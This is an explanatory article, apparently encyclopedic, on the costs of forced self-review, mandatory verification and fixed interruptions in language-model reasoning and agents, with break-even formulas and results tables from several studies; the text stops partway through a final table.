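# The costs of blanket self-check prompts and interruptions in AI reasoning

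## What are blanket self-checks, and why are they used?

A blanket check is a rule that makes an AI system review, verify or prolong its work on every task or at fixed intervals, whether or not anything suggests a mistake. When the system does the checking itself, the rule is a blanket self-check. Developers write such rules into the standing instructions of chatbots and coding assistants, and into the software that runs them. The alternative is a triggered check, which runs only when a specified condition is met, such as a failed test or the same action repeated several times with the same result. Both kinds of check can catch errors, and both have drawbacks, which a blanket check imposes even on work that was already right.

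### How a model reasons and how an agent acts

A language model writes text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it. Written intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, can therefore help, because later steps can draw on earlier ones. *Using GPT-4.1*, OpenAI's guide for developers who use that April 2025 model, compares a chain of thought to the model "thinking out loud" and notes that the extra tokens increase the bill and the wait. GPT-4.1 writes a chain of thought only on request. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long one before it answers.

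An agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools and seeing the results. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) set out the pattern that many agents follow. They prompted PaLM-540B, a Google model, to alternate between thoughts, actions and observations. To answer a question using Wikipedia, the model writes a thought about what it needs to find, issues a search command, and reads the first sentences of the page that comes back. It then writes a thought about those sentences and continues in this way until it submits an answer. A thought adds to the text from which the model continues but changes nothing in the outside world. The full record of the agent's steps on one task is called its trajectory.

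If the model criticizes its own work during a self-check, that criticism also becomes part of the text that every later step depends on, whether it is sound or mistaken.

### Four practices

Forced reflection makes a model criticise or reconsider its answer whether or not it has detected a problem. The prompts are usually short. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) had models review a finished solution and "point out any errors in the reasoning or arithmetic", then gave each model its own critique and asked for an improved solution.

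Mandatory verification requires a model to check its work before it finishes or acts. In its published prompt for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, OpenAI tells GPT-4.1 that "you must test your code rigorously using the tools provided" and that it should do so many times. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) includes a gentler version. The agent must compare its result with the original requirements before it marks the task complete, but it may cite evidence it already has and must not repeat checks "merely to demonstrate verification".

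In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) control how long a model reasons with a method called budget forcing. To prolong the reasoning, their software suppresses the marker that would end it and inserts the word "Wait". To cut the reasoning short, the software inserts the marker itself, and the model goes on to its answer. In their example, the model counts the letter r in "raspberry", arrives at two and tries to stop. After "Wait", it rereads the question, counts again and gets three. The software doesn't check whether the count is right, so it would have inserted the same word after a correct one.

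Interruption at fixed intervals stops an agent after a set number of steps or a set time so that the agent or a person can review progress. An instruction might read, "After every ten actions, stop and summarise what you have done before you go on." *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar rule for an agent doing household tasks in a text-based simulation. Once the agent had taken more than 30 actions, it had to stop, write down what had gone wrong and start the task again. This was a single limit rather than a recurring stop, and the researchers chose it because they took a long run as a sign of poor planning.

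In practice, these methods overlap. OpenAI's suggested prompt for GPT-4.1 agents also tells the model to "reflect extensively on the outcomes of the previous function calls" (a function call is one use of a tool). This forces the model to reflect, and it also interrupts the model at every step because it applies before each new call.

### Where the practices came from

Forced reflection became a standard technique in 2023. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had a model write a draft, comment on it and rewrite it, for up to four rounds, with no further training. Across seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, they reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points over a single pass. Shinn and colleagues applied the idea to agents the same year. When their agent received a signal that it had failed, it wrote and stored a lesson for itself, then tried again. Over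 repeated trials, it completed 130 of 134 household tasks. The standing instruction in the GPT-4.1 guide, by contrast, applies whether or not there is a sign of failure.

Reasoning models arrived in late 2024, when OpenAI's o1 showed that accuracy could rise steadily with the amount of computation a model spends on its answer. Many groups tried to reproduce the effect. Budget forcing, published in January 2025, was meant as the simplest way to do so. Muennighoff and colleagues trained an existing model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on 1,000 worked questions. Repeatedly adding "Wait" to its reasoning then raised its score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 50% to 57%, a gain of two problems out of 30.

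Developers' guides have also spread the habit. OpenAI recommended three reminders for every GPT-4.1 agent: keep going until the problem is solved, use tools instead of guessing, and plan and reflect around each tool call. It reported that together they raised its internal SWE-bench Verified score by close to 20%. Only the last reminder is a self-check, so we can infer little about reflection alone from that figure. OpenAI reported a 4% gain from explicit planning alone. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI publishes prompting guide for GPT-5.1*, the company repeated the reminder to plan and reflect in its GPT-5.1 guide, for a setting in which the model writes no reasoning unless prompted.

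By contrast, OpenAI's more recent *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* warns developers against carrying over every instruction from older prompts. OpenAI says that earlier models needed more help to stay on track and that detailed process instructions can now "add noise". For coding agents, it still wants developers to be explicit about tests and acceptance criteria. Its advice has moved from prescribing the model's procedure towards describing what the finished work must satisfy.

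### The case for checking everything

An early mistake can undermine every step that depends on it. Shinn and colleagues found a common failure in which an agent wrongly believes it is holding an object, takes a long series of actions that require the object, and cannot trace the problem back to the original mistake. A check right after the mistake would have prevented those wasted actions. Work can also be lost at the very end. Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *FIRE*, describe an agent that writes a working server, confirms that it responds and declares the task done. The server then shuts down with the agent's session, so the grading program finds nothing running. They gave three versions of GPT-5.6 two attempts under identical conditions at each of 87 command-line tasks. Each version passed 16 to 19 of the tasks on only one of the two attempts. On those tasks, the model could evidently reach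 a solution but did not reliably deliver it, which makes a final check seem like an easy safeguard.

Checking can also be easier than producing. One task in *Self-Refine* was to write a sentence containing 20 to 30 given words, where it is easier to find the missing words than to fit them all in. A round of self-criticism raised GPT-4's score on this task from 15 to 45. In mathematics, the same procedure raised its score only from 92.9% to 93.1%. *Self-Refine* attributes this small gain to the models' inability to tell whether an error was present. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the problems was that everything looked good. When an outside source could tell the model that its answer was wrong, the gains in mathematics exceeded five points. Ease of checking is therefore a good reason for self-checks only on tasks where flaws are easy to see.

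The last argument, probably the one that most appeals to organisations, is that a uniform rule is easy to audit. An operator who requires verification on every task can count the verifications and see at once if one is missing. A triggered check can fail to run without anyone noticing, as Mirzaei found with a version of Reflexion that retried only when the model rated its own answer incorrect. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from 2024, rated its answer correct on all 300 questions, so the retry never ran, although the model scored only 46% on the harder half. Triggers can also fire too often. An early rule from Agarwal and Jain, meant for tasks with a server that had to stay running, fired on 82 of 178 trials because it misclassified ordinary scripts as servers.

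This advantage of uniform rules is real but narrower than it looks, because a log of completed checks shows only that the checks took place. In the mathematics experiment, such a log would have recorded ChatGPT's verdicts as completed checks whether or not they were correct.

### What a check can cost

The most serious harm from a self-check is that it can lead a model to drop a correct answer or an agent to abandon a sound approach. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to measure this by running the same tasks with and without the check and comparing the outcomes task by task. The recovery rate, r, is the fraction of tasks failed without the check that succeed with it. The disruption rate, d, is the fraction of tasks completed successfully without the check that fail with it. Whether the check raises the overall score depends on both rates and on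 how often the agent fails without it. The experiments used triggered checks, in which a separate model predicted failure and intervened, so disruption is not unique to blanket checks. But a blanket check puts every successful trajectory at risk, while a triggered check does so only when it fires by mistake.

The extra tokens and time are easier to measure. Three rounds of criticism and revision take seven calls to the model, instead of the one needed for a plain answer. In Mirzaei's runs with Qwen2.5-1.5B on school arithmetic problems, the average rose from 292 tokens to 1,784. The rounds must also run in sequence, so the user waits for all of them. Extra reasoning doesn't always improve accuracy, either. In *Budget Internalization* (2026), whose experiments include the small model Qwen3.5-4B, adding "Wait" made a specially trained model use more tokens but did not restore the accuracy gains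 that usually come with a larger budget.

When the check goes to a person, it uses up human attention. Many agents ask a person to allow or refuse a proposed action, and each of these approval prompts takes time to read and leaves less care for the next. Hospitals have long had this problem, because their computers warn clinicians about drug interactions, doses and vital signs far more often than the warnings matter. *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, cites a study in which primary-care clinicians received more than 100 alerts a day, and describes how busy staff come to ignore critical warnings along with trivial ones. It also notes that software developers have hesitated to remove alerts for fear of liability if a patient then comes to harm. The makers of AI agents may well share that fear.

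### Why a gain over a single attempt proves little

If a developer adds a round of self-review and accuracy rises by five points, the review may not be the cause. The model has also written several times as much text, which can raise accuracy without any review. Mirzaei shows how large this effect can be. On 150 arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 70.1% with one sampled answer per problem. Without being asked to check its work, it scored 80.9% when the most common of 16 independent answers was used.

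A fair test of a self-check compares it with an alternative that can use as many tokens. A method that makes seven calls has to beat about seven fresh attempts, and in Mirzaei's experiments no self-checking method reliably did. When the answer is a number or a formula, the alternative can be to take the most common answer among those attempts. Two summaries of a report are almost never identical, so open-ended writing has no most common answer, and self-criticism is compared with a weaker alternative.

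A self-check also interrupts an agent, and an agent made to look again at the end of a task might fix its work however the request is worded. Agarwal and Jain therefore compared their targeted rules with a sham that stopped the agent at the same moments but supplied only generic review text. Comparing the rules only with an uninterrupted agent would not have separated the effect of the advice from that of the pause. They also tested two blanket checks, an instruction to verify the result on every task and a general request to reconsider.

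Some experiments also give the model information that it would lack in real use. When Shinn and colleagues tested their method on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several Wikipedia passages, the software graded each answer against the correct one. The agent retried only the questions it had failed, so it could not replace a correct answer with a wrong one. A model working for a real user rarely has the answer key and must work out for itself which answers to retry.

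## How can a check that catches errors still lower the overall score?

On easy tasks, most of a model's first answers are already right, so reviewing them gives it far more chances to introduce errors than to fix them. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions*, gave Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 Meta model, 3,270 yes-or-no reading questions from the BoolQ benchmark. The model then revised each answer without any new information.

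| | Wrong after revision | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong at first** | 227 | 122 (recovered) |
| **Right at first** | 159 (disrupted) | 2,762 |

The model started with 2,921 right answers and only 349 wrong ones. The revision fixed 35% of the wrong answers and spoiled 5.4% of the right ones. Because there were so many more right answers to spoil, it lost 159 and gained 122, and accuracy fell from 89.3% to 88.2%.

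### The break-even failure rate

The same arithmetic works for any check, whether on single answers or on an agent's whole trajectory. Let p be the share of tasks that fail without the check. The check recovers a fraction r of those, which adds p·r to the success rate, and disrupts a fraction d of the rest, which takes away (1 − p)·d. So:

change in success rate = p·r − (1 − p)·d

The score doesn't change when p·r equals (1 − p)·d, which gives a break-even failure rate of d/(r + d). A check raises the score if the system's failure rate without the check is above the break-even rate, and lowers it if the failure rate is below. For Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ, the break-even rate was 13.5% and the failure rate was 10.7%.

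By contrast, an intervention can raise the score of an agent that nearly always fails. Vasudev and colleagues ran a pilot on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, with an agent built on Qwen-3-8B that failed about 89% of the time. Their intervention recovered about 12% of the failures and disrupted about 56% of the successes, so the break-even failure rate was 56/(12 + 56), or about 82%. The agent's failure rate was above that, and the formula predicts a gain of 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 points. The measured gain was 4.7 points, and rounding explains the difference.

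An intervention raises the overall score when recoveries outnumber disruptions, whatever their rates. The intervention in this pilot helped even though the disruption rate was more than four times the recovery rate. The paper gives only percentages for the pilot, but they fit 150 runs (50 tasks, three times each), with 16 recoveries among 134 failures and 9 disruptions among 16 successes. Vasudev and colleagues confuse counts with rates when they write "d/r < 1" for cases in which recoveries outnumber disruptions. By their definitions, d and r are rates, and d/r in the pilot was about 4.7.

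Doctors have long used the same rule. In Pauker and Kassirer's classic model, described in *The threshold model revisited*, a doctor should treat a patient when the probability of disease exceeds a threshold. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives that threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. Replacing B with r and H with d gives d/(r + d).

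The more often a system already succeeds, the harder it is for a check to raise its score. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, calculates that for a check to help, r must be more than three times d when the system succeeds on 75% of tasks, and more than 19 times d when it succeeds on 95%. At 95%, a check that disrupts more than one success in 19 lowers the score even if it repairs every failure. In an early example from *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023), one correction method would have raised accuracy on a task about tracking shuffled objects from 50% to 68.6%, but would have lowered it from 99% to 92.8%. These figures imply an r of about 44% and a d of about 7%. A review prompt that raised an old model's score can therefore lower a better model's score, even if both rates stay the same.

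The formula is exact for tasks that someone has already counted, but for new tasks it is a forecast, and r and d may well change. They depend on the tasks, the prompt and whatever else the model sees. Reitich had one model solve 500 arithmetic problems and then solve them again with another model's worked solutions in view. With Mistral's solutions in view, Llama 3.2 corrected 32 of its wrong answers and changed 114 right answers to wrong ones. When Reitich swapped the roles, Mistral corrected 263 wrong answers and changed 10 right answers to wrong ones.

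### An accurate critic that made agents worse

Vasudev and colleagues tested the common assumption that if a second model can predict an agent's failure, it helps to step in. They trained a very small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, as the predictor, or critic, on 7,636 steps from agents' trajectories, labelling each step by whether the task ended in success. On tasks held back from training, the critic reached an AUROC of 0.94, which means it had a 94% chance of assigning a higher risk of failure to a randomly chosen failing case than to a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing at random would score 0.5. The 1,372 test samples came from only 21 tasks, so the figure is less certain than it would be if each sample came from a different task.

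When the critic estimated the probability of failure at above 60%, the software intervened in one of two ways. A rollback undid the agent's latest action and let it try again. A warning kept the action but added a message that it might lead to failure and that the agent should reconsider. The researchers tried each method with the critic's raw scores and with scores adjusted for overconfidence, which made four variants. An agent could take 15 actions per task and receive at most three interventions.

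The agents used three open-weight models from 2025: Qwen-3-8B, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1. They attempted 202 ALFWorld tasks and answered 100 questions from HotPotQA and 30 from GAIA, a benchmark of research questions that call for web browsing and other tools. The table gives success rates, averaged over two or three runs.

| Benchmark | Agent's model | No intervention | Best variant | Worst variant |
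|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 49.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 34.7% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | 8.9% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% | 23.3% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% | 12.2% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 13.4% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | 15.3% |

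No variant scored higher than leaving the agent alone on HotPotQA or GAIA. MiniMax-M2.1 lost about 26 points on HotPotQA even with the best variant. The largest gain in any test was 2.8 points, for Qwen-3-8B on ALFWorld.

In every disrupted run, the agent would have finished correctly within its first two steps if the software had not intervened. One question asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. Qwen-3-8B had the right answer at once, but the critic fired and the agent started a search. The search set off the critic again, and the agent ran out of steps without submitting an answer. This kind of failure accounts for much of MiniMax-M2.1's collapse, in which the share of HotPotQA questions it left unanswered rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

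A better critic could have helped only to a limited extent. Qwen-3-8B scored 57% on HotPotQA without interventions. When the researchers rolled it back at random moments, as often as the critic would have, it scored 49%. It scored 51% when the critic chose the moments, and 54% with the best of six trigger thresholds. The researchers also estimated the gain from perfect prediction by counting only the interventions on runs that would otherwise have failed. This sets d to zero and leaves a gain of p·r, which was 7.7 points for Qwen-3-8B, 4.7 for GLM-4.7 and 4.0 for MiniMax-M2.1. Running each task twice and keeping the better result would have gained 11.0, 6.7 and 11.0 points, respectively. Both estimates assume knowledge that no real system has, but they suggest that a second attempt helps more than a well-timed interruption.

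The paper's figures for r and d don't always match its scores. An appendix lists 61 recoveries and 62 disruptions for MiniMax-M2.1 across HotPotQA and GAIA, which would have left its success rate almost unchanged. The success rates, which the paper also reports run by run, are more reliable. The counts do match the scores in one HotPotQA run of 100 questions with Qwen-3-8B, where 7 of 42 failures recovered and 11 of 58 successes turned into failures. The agent's failure rate of 42% was below the break-even rate of 53%, and its score fell by four points.

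### What a 50-task pilot can reveal

Vasudev and colleagues recommend a trial on 50 to 100 tasks before deploying an intervention. The developer estimates p, r and d from the trial and goes ahead only if p exceeds d/(r + d) by a safe margin. Their ALFWorld pilot correctly predicted the direction of the effect on the full set of 202 tasks but overestimated its size. The agent succeeded on only 5.8% of the full set without help. At that success rate, the pilot's r and d imply a gain of about 8 points, but rollback gained at most 2.1.

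Small numbers are one reason. An agent that fails 89% of the time has few successes to disrupt, so the estimate of d comes from only about 16 runs. The 95% confidence interval for 9 out of 16 is about 33% to 77%, and the true uncertainty is greater because the runs repeat the same tasks. A split of 16 recoveries to 9 disruptions is not strong evidence of a benefit either, because 25 coin tosses would come out at least that uneven nearly a quarter of the time. A very capable agent, by contrast, has few failures from which to estimate r.

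Outcomes also change by chance between runs under the same conditions. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of agents that build websites, compares two such sets of first attempts, with the models on their least random setting. With MiniMax M2.7, 113 of 980 tasks passed in one set and failed in the other. With GLM-5, 104 of 820 did. A developer who had added a check that had no effect between the two sets would have counted these changes as recoveries and disruptions.

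When an agent seldom succeeds, chance can make d look very large. Suppose every task in the ALFWorld pilot had the same 10.7% chance of success. About 89% of the tasks that succeeded in the first run would then fail in a second run, even with no intervention, and would be counted as disrupted. Chance may explain some, perhaps most, of the pilot's 56%. Running the agent twice without the check would show how much.

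Chance flips mostly, but not entirely, cancel out in the total score. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports running six agent configurations ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, with single-run scores varying by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. The 2.8-point gain on ALFWorld is an average over three runs, with a p-value of 0.014. But Vasudev and colleagues calculate that their experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 4 points or more, and they treat the gain as evidence of direction more than size. The 26-point loss is far too large for chance to explain.

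A pilot must also resemble the work that follows it. When Reitich estimated the rates on one sample of arithmetic problems and applied them to a new sample with the same mix of difficulty, the predicted accuracy was off by less than a point on average. When the new sample contained problems of only one difficulty level, the average error was about seven points. Using separate rates for each level reduced that error to under four points.

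### Checks that fire only on suspicion

A triggered check leaves some tasks alone. Let s be its sensitivity, the share of would-be failures on which it fires, and f its false-trigger rate, the share of would-be successes on which it fires anyway. If r and d now describe only the tasks on which the check fires, then:

change in success rate = p·s·r − (1 − p)·f·d

A blanket check is the case in which s and f are both 1. (Vasudev and colleagues compared whole runs with and without the critic, so their r and d already include its misses and false alarms. Multiplying them by s and f would count those twice.)

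If an agent fails on 20% of its tasks (p), and a review repairs 30% of failures (r) and spoils 10% of successes (d), running the review on every task lowers the success rate by 2 percentage points. If a trigger runs the review on 80% of would-be failures (s) and 10% of would-be successes (f), the success rate rises by 4 points instead. A trigger that fires at random has equal s and f, so it reduces the loss but can't produce a gain. For a gain, s/f must exceed (1 − p)·d/(p·r), which is about 1.3 here. If the agent improves until it fails on only 2% of tasks, the trigger must be more than 16 times as likely to fire on a would-be failure as on a would-be success.

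Zhang trained classifiers to decide from a model's first answer whether to request a revision. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while selective revision raised it to 86.0%. On Corr2Cause, a test of causal reasoning, revising every answer raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but selective revision left it at 56.1% because the classifier failed to request useful revisions. Zhang calls the selective results exploratory because the surviving records do not establish that every classifier was tested on questions it had not seen in training.

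These formulas weight a recovery and a disruption equally, but a designer can multiply d by some factor when spoiled work is worse than an unrepaired failure.

### When checks repeat

Many blanket rules require repeated checks, such as one every ten steps or three rounds of review. Suppose each check has an independent risk d of ruining sound work, and nothing later repairs the damage. After k checks, the share of sound work lost is 1 − (1 − d)^k. At a risk of 2% per check, ten checks ruin 18% of the work that would have succeeded, and fifty ruin 64%.

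Later checks can also undo earlier damage. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) models a series of revisions in which r and d stay constant and each round starts from the last answer. Accuracy then approaches r/(r + d), whatever its starting value. At that level, which is one minus the break-even failure rate, further revision makes no net difference. Repeated revision therefore raises the accuracy of weaker systems and lowers that of stronger ones. With the rates that Zhang measured for Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ, accuracy would settle at 86.5%, almost three points below its level before any revision.

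Yang and colleagues found that these predicted curves closely matched five rounds of actual revision by eight models, including Llama3-8B and GPT-4 Turbo. The models received only the latest answer in each round, which makes constant rates more plausible than they would be for an agent that keeps its whole history. In *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, Liu and Meng use the same arithmetic to derive a stopping rule, under which a model revises again only while r/d is greater than the ratio of right answers to wrong ones.

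Real checks can do less or more damage than a constant, independent risk would predict. If a fifth of tasks each carry a 10% risk per check and the rest carry none, the average risk is still 2%, but fifty checks ruin about 20% of the work instead of 64%, because only the fragile tasks can be ruined. On the other hand, *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that the longer correct answers stayed in the correction loop, the less able models were to recognise them, so d rises with each round. One intervention can also trigger another. In the HotPotQA run with 11 disruptions, 78 of the 100 questions had at least three interventions, often because the agent's response to one set off the next.

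Reitich tested whether multiplying rates measured separately for two steps predicts their combined result. Mistral revised its answers after seeing Llama 3.2's solutions, and Qwen 2.5 then checked the revised answers and could replace them. The prediction was close to the measured result on average, but it was off by as much as 13 points for some groups of problems. Whether an answer was right after the first step did not fully determine what happened to it in the second.

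### When self-verification is guaranteed to help

Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, prove that under some conditions self-checking cannot lower accuracy. In their model of reasoning, a problem takes n steps. At each one, the system proposes a step, which is correct with probability μ, and then labels it right or wrong. If the label is "wrong", the system discards the step and proposes another from exactly the same position. It makes two kinds of error: it rejects a share e₋ of correct steps and accepts a share e₊ of wrong ones. Given unlimited attempts, checking does at least as well as not checking if and only if

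e₋ + e₊ ≤ 1

The system proposes and accepts a correct step with probability μ(1 − e₋), and a wrong one with probability (1 − μ)e₊. Correct steps therefore make up a larger share of what it accepts than of what it proposes whenever it accepts correct steps at a higher rate than wrong ones (1 − e₋ > e₊). Random labels accept both at the same rate, so they leave the share unchanged. With μ at 90% and ten steps, a system that never checks gets 35% of problems right. A system with a mediocre checker, which rejects 20% of correct steps and accepts 40% of wrong ones, gets 58% right.

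So a barely competent verifier is enough for the theorem, while a critic with an AUROC of 0.94 did harm in Vasudev and colleagues' experiments. The main difference is what happens after a false alarm. In the theorem, the system can find a wrongly rejected step again as easily as before, so it loses only time. The agents on HotPotQA had 15 actions and often did not return to a correct answer after the critic had flagged it. The wording of the critic's feedback cannot explain all of the harm, since silent rollbacks also left Qwen-3-8B about three points below its unaided score.

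Yu and colleagues also consider a case closer to this, in which each rejection makes the next attempt less likely to succeed. Let k be the smallest ratio of the chance that the system proposes and accepts a correct step on one attempt to the same chance on the previous attempt. Checking is then sure to help if e₋/(k(1 − μ)) + e₊ < 1, where e₋ and μ refer to the first attempt and e₊ is the worst value over all attempts. With μ at 90%, k at 0.8 and e₊ at 40%, the system must reject fewer than 5% of correct steps to meet this condition, compared with 60% under the simpler theorem. The stricter condition isn't necessary, so a system that fails it might still gain from checking. But it tightens as μ rises, so the strongest systems again have the least room for false alarms.

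To test the theory, the researchers trained transformers (the type of neural network behind language models) from scratch on multiplication and Sudoku. The networks had 1, 4 or 16 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a typical language model. Checking and retrying made the 4- and 16-million-parameter networks more accurate on hard problems of the kind they had trained on, such as multiplying six- to eight-digit numbers. It did not help the smallest networks, and a high rate of rejecting correct steps badly hurt the smallest multiplication network. The best Sudoku network matched OpenAI's o3-mini, and the best multiplication network beat DeepSeek-R1 on problems within its training range. The networks learned from example steps that a program had used the rules to label right or wrong, an advantage general-purpose models usually lack.

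Yu and colleagues then trained the multiplication networks further with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers. Accuracy rose on familiar kinds of problem and hardly changed on longer ones. The networks rejected fewer correct steps but accepted more wrong ones, so they had become more lenient but no better at telling the two apart. The researchers attribute this to the limit on attempts during training, since every false rejection used one up.

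## Does telling a model to review its answer improve it?

A model that reviews its own answer to a reasoning problem without new information usually gains little accuracy and often loses some. Most of the evidence comes from small or older models. Asking the model a specific question, such as whether the tools in a plan can do the job, has sometimes helped a lot, including with models released in 2026.

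### The early gains and the first doubts

In 2023, *Self-Refine* and *Reflexion* made self-review look like an easy way to improve a model's answers on almost any task. Later that year, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, by Huang, Chen and colleagues, challenged that view. According to Mirzaei's summary, models often made their answers worse when nobody told them whether the first answer was right. Reported gains often came from experiments that used the correct answer to decide when to stop, as Reflexion's test on HotPotQA did, so the review could not change a right answer to a wrong one.

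Repeated requests to fix an answer may suggest to a model that the answer was wrong. To remove this subtler hint as well, Li, Yang and Ettinger (2024), in *When Hindsight is Not 20/20*, had a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 write four separate answers to each question and criticise each one. The model then gave a final answer after seeing all four answers and critiques.

The results were mixed. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the final answers' similarity to the reference answers rose from 66.8 to 72.8 on an automatic measure. On HotPotQA, accuracy fell from 80.3% to 76.2% in a manual check of 1,000 answers. The critiques caused both changes. Given its four answers without critiques, the model scored 60.7 on TruthfulQA and 80.8% on HotPotQA.

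Li and colleagues then tested when critiques help. They gave the model ten candidate answers to each HotPotQA question, some of them deliberately wrong. Critiques stopped helping once about 20% of the candidates were right on questions that people rated easy, about 30% on medium questions and about 50% on hard ones. Without critiques, the model mostly followed the majority of its candidates. Critiques made it do so less often, which helps when the majority is wrong but hurts when it is right.

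The break-even formula predicts this pattern, which suggests that a developer can sample a few answers and request a review only if they differ. This rule needs no answer key, but it misses errors that the model repeats in every sample.

### When a program does the checking

Reviewing an answer involves both judging it and trying the problem again. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, separated the two by using puzzles whose answers a short program can check with certainty. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers into an expression that equals 24. Graph colouring means colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points have the same colour. Blocksworld requires a plan for rearranging stacked blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same problem with the familiar words replaced to disguise it.

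The June 2023 version of GPT-4 proposed an answer and then judged it in a separate query. If it judged the answer wrong, the software added the criticism to a record of all earlier attempts and asked for a new answer, for up to 15 rounds. In other setups, a program judged the answers instead. The table shows how many of 100 problems GPT-4 solved in each setup.

| Puzzle | One attempt | GPT-4 judges its own answers | Program says right or wrong | Fresh attempts until the program accepts one (up to 15) |
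|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 9 |

Self-review lowered the score on three of the four puzzles. The drops on the Game of 24 and Mystery Blocksworld are small enough to be chance, but the score on graph colouring fell too far for chance to explain. In a separate test of how well GPT-4 judges answers, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, often citing links that did not exist. It was still right 72% of the time overall, because it rejected nearly everything and most of the colourings in the test were wrong. A checker's overall accuracy can therefore fail to show how often it rejects correct answers, which is the most damaging error. On Blocksworld, GPT-4 rejected only 24 of 155 correct plans, and self-review improved the score.

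The last column shows GPT-4's results without feedback. It answered the original prompt from scratch each time until the program accepted an answer or the attempts ran out. This worked about as well as telling it that each previous answer was wrong, except on the Game of 24. On every puzzle, 25 fresh attempts did better than 15 rounds of that feedback. Most of the benefit of "reflection" in these experiments came from extra attempts and a verdict that was always correct. Detailed feedback mattered only on Blocksworld, where naming the first error in each failed plan raised the score from 60 to 87.

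### How much the wording matters

Many review prompts imply that the answer contains an error. In *Self-Reflection Outcome is Sensitive to Prompt Construction*, Liu, AlDahoul and colleagues (2024) took four such prompts from earlier research and wrote a milder version of each. They tested all eight on Llama-3 8B, a small Meta model from 2024, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic subjects.

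The model scored 64.4% before any review. Its score fell to 57.8% with the prompt "What's the problem with the response below?" and to 63.5% with "Verify that the response below is correct." The milder prompt did better in every pair, but all eight prompts lowered the model's score. With the worst prompt, the score fell to 47.4% and the model rejected 40% of its correct answers.

A second experiment, on the school arithmetic problems of GSM8K, shows what the milder wording changes.

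| Prompt | Accuracy | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 82.5% | – | – |
| Look for mistakes | 64.3% | 24.6% | 60.3% |
| Verify that the answer is correct | 82.6% | 1.4% | 95.0% |
| Do both | 81.3% | 3.1% | 90.5% |

The verification prompt was safe because it almost never led the model to change anything. A prompt to look for mistakes caught many more of them but also rejected a quarter of the right answers. The wording mostly changed how readily the model declared an error, without giving it a good way to tell right answers from wrong ones. On MMLU, even the best combination of prompts gained only about one point. A developer who adds a gentle review prompt and sees no harm may therefore be using extra tokens for no benefit.

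### Reviewing an answer or trying again

A harmless review still has to compete with other uses of the same tokens. Mirzaei made that comparison for seven methods:

- a plain chain of thought
- a prompt to plan before solving
- Self-Refine, with three rounds of criticism and revision
- Reflexion, which retries only if the model judges its answer incorrect
- a forced version of Reflexion, which always reflects and retries three times
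- Best-of-N, in which the model writes eight answers and picks one
- a debate among three copies of the model

The models were Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion, 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, released in 2024. Each method was tested on 150 arithmetic problems from GSM8K and 150 competition problems from MATH-500. All seven methods ran on the two smaller models and four of them ran on the largest, which makes 36 comparisons across the two problem sets. Each comparison was between a method and a vote. For the vote, the model answered the question afresh as many times as it could within the number of tokens the method used, and the most common answer was chosen.

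In the 36 comparisons, no method did reliably better than the vote. Methods did reliably worse in ten, and the other 26 showed no clear difference. All ten involved Self-Refine, forced Reflexion or Best-of-N, the three methods in which the model inspects its own work. These three scored below the vote in all 18 of their comparisons, by 2.4 to 14.1 points.

The evidence is weaker than those counts suggest, because only two of the ten losses remain significant after correcting for all 36 statistical tests. Mirzaei also grouped the three methods together after seeing the results, and comparisons that share questions are not independent. The consistency is still hard to dismiss, since the three methods fell behind with every model on both tests.

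The scores for Self-Refine show where the loss comes from.

| Model and test | One answer | After Self-Refine | Vote at the same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, arithmetic | 72.0% | 72.0% | 78.3% |
| 1.5B, competition | 47.3% | 47.3% | 53.6% |
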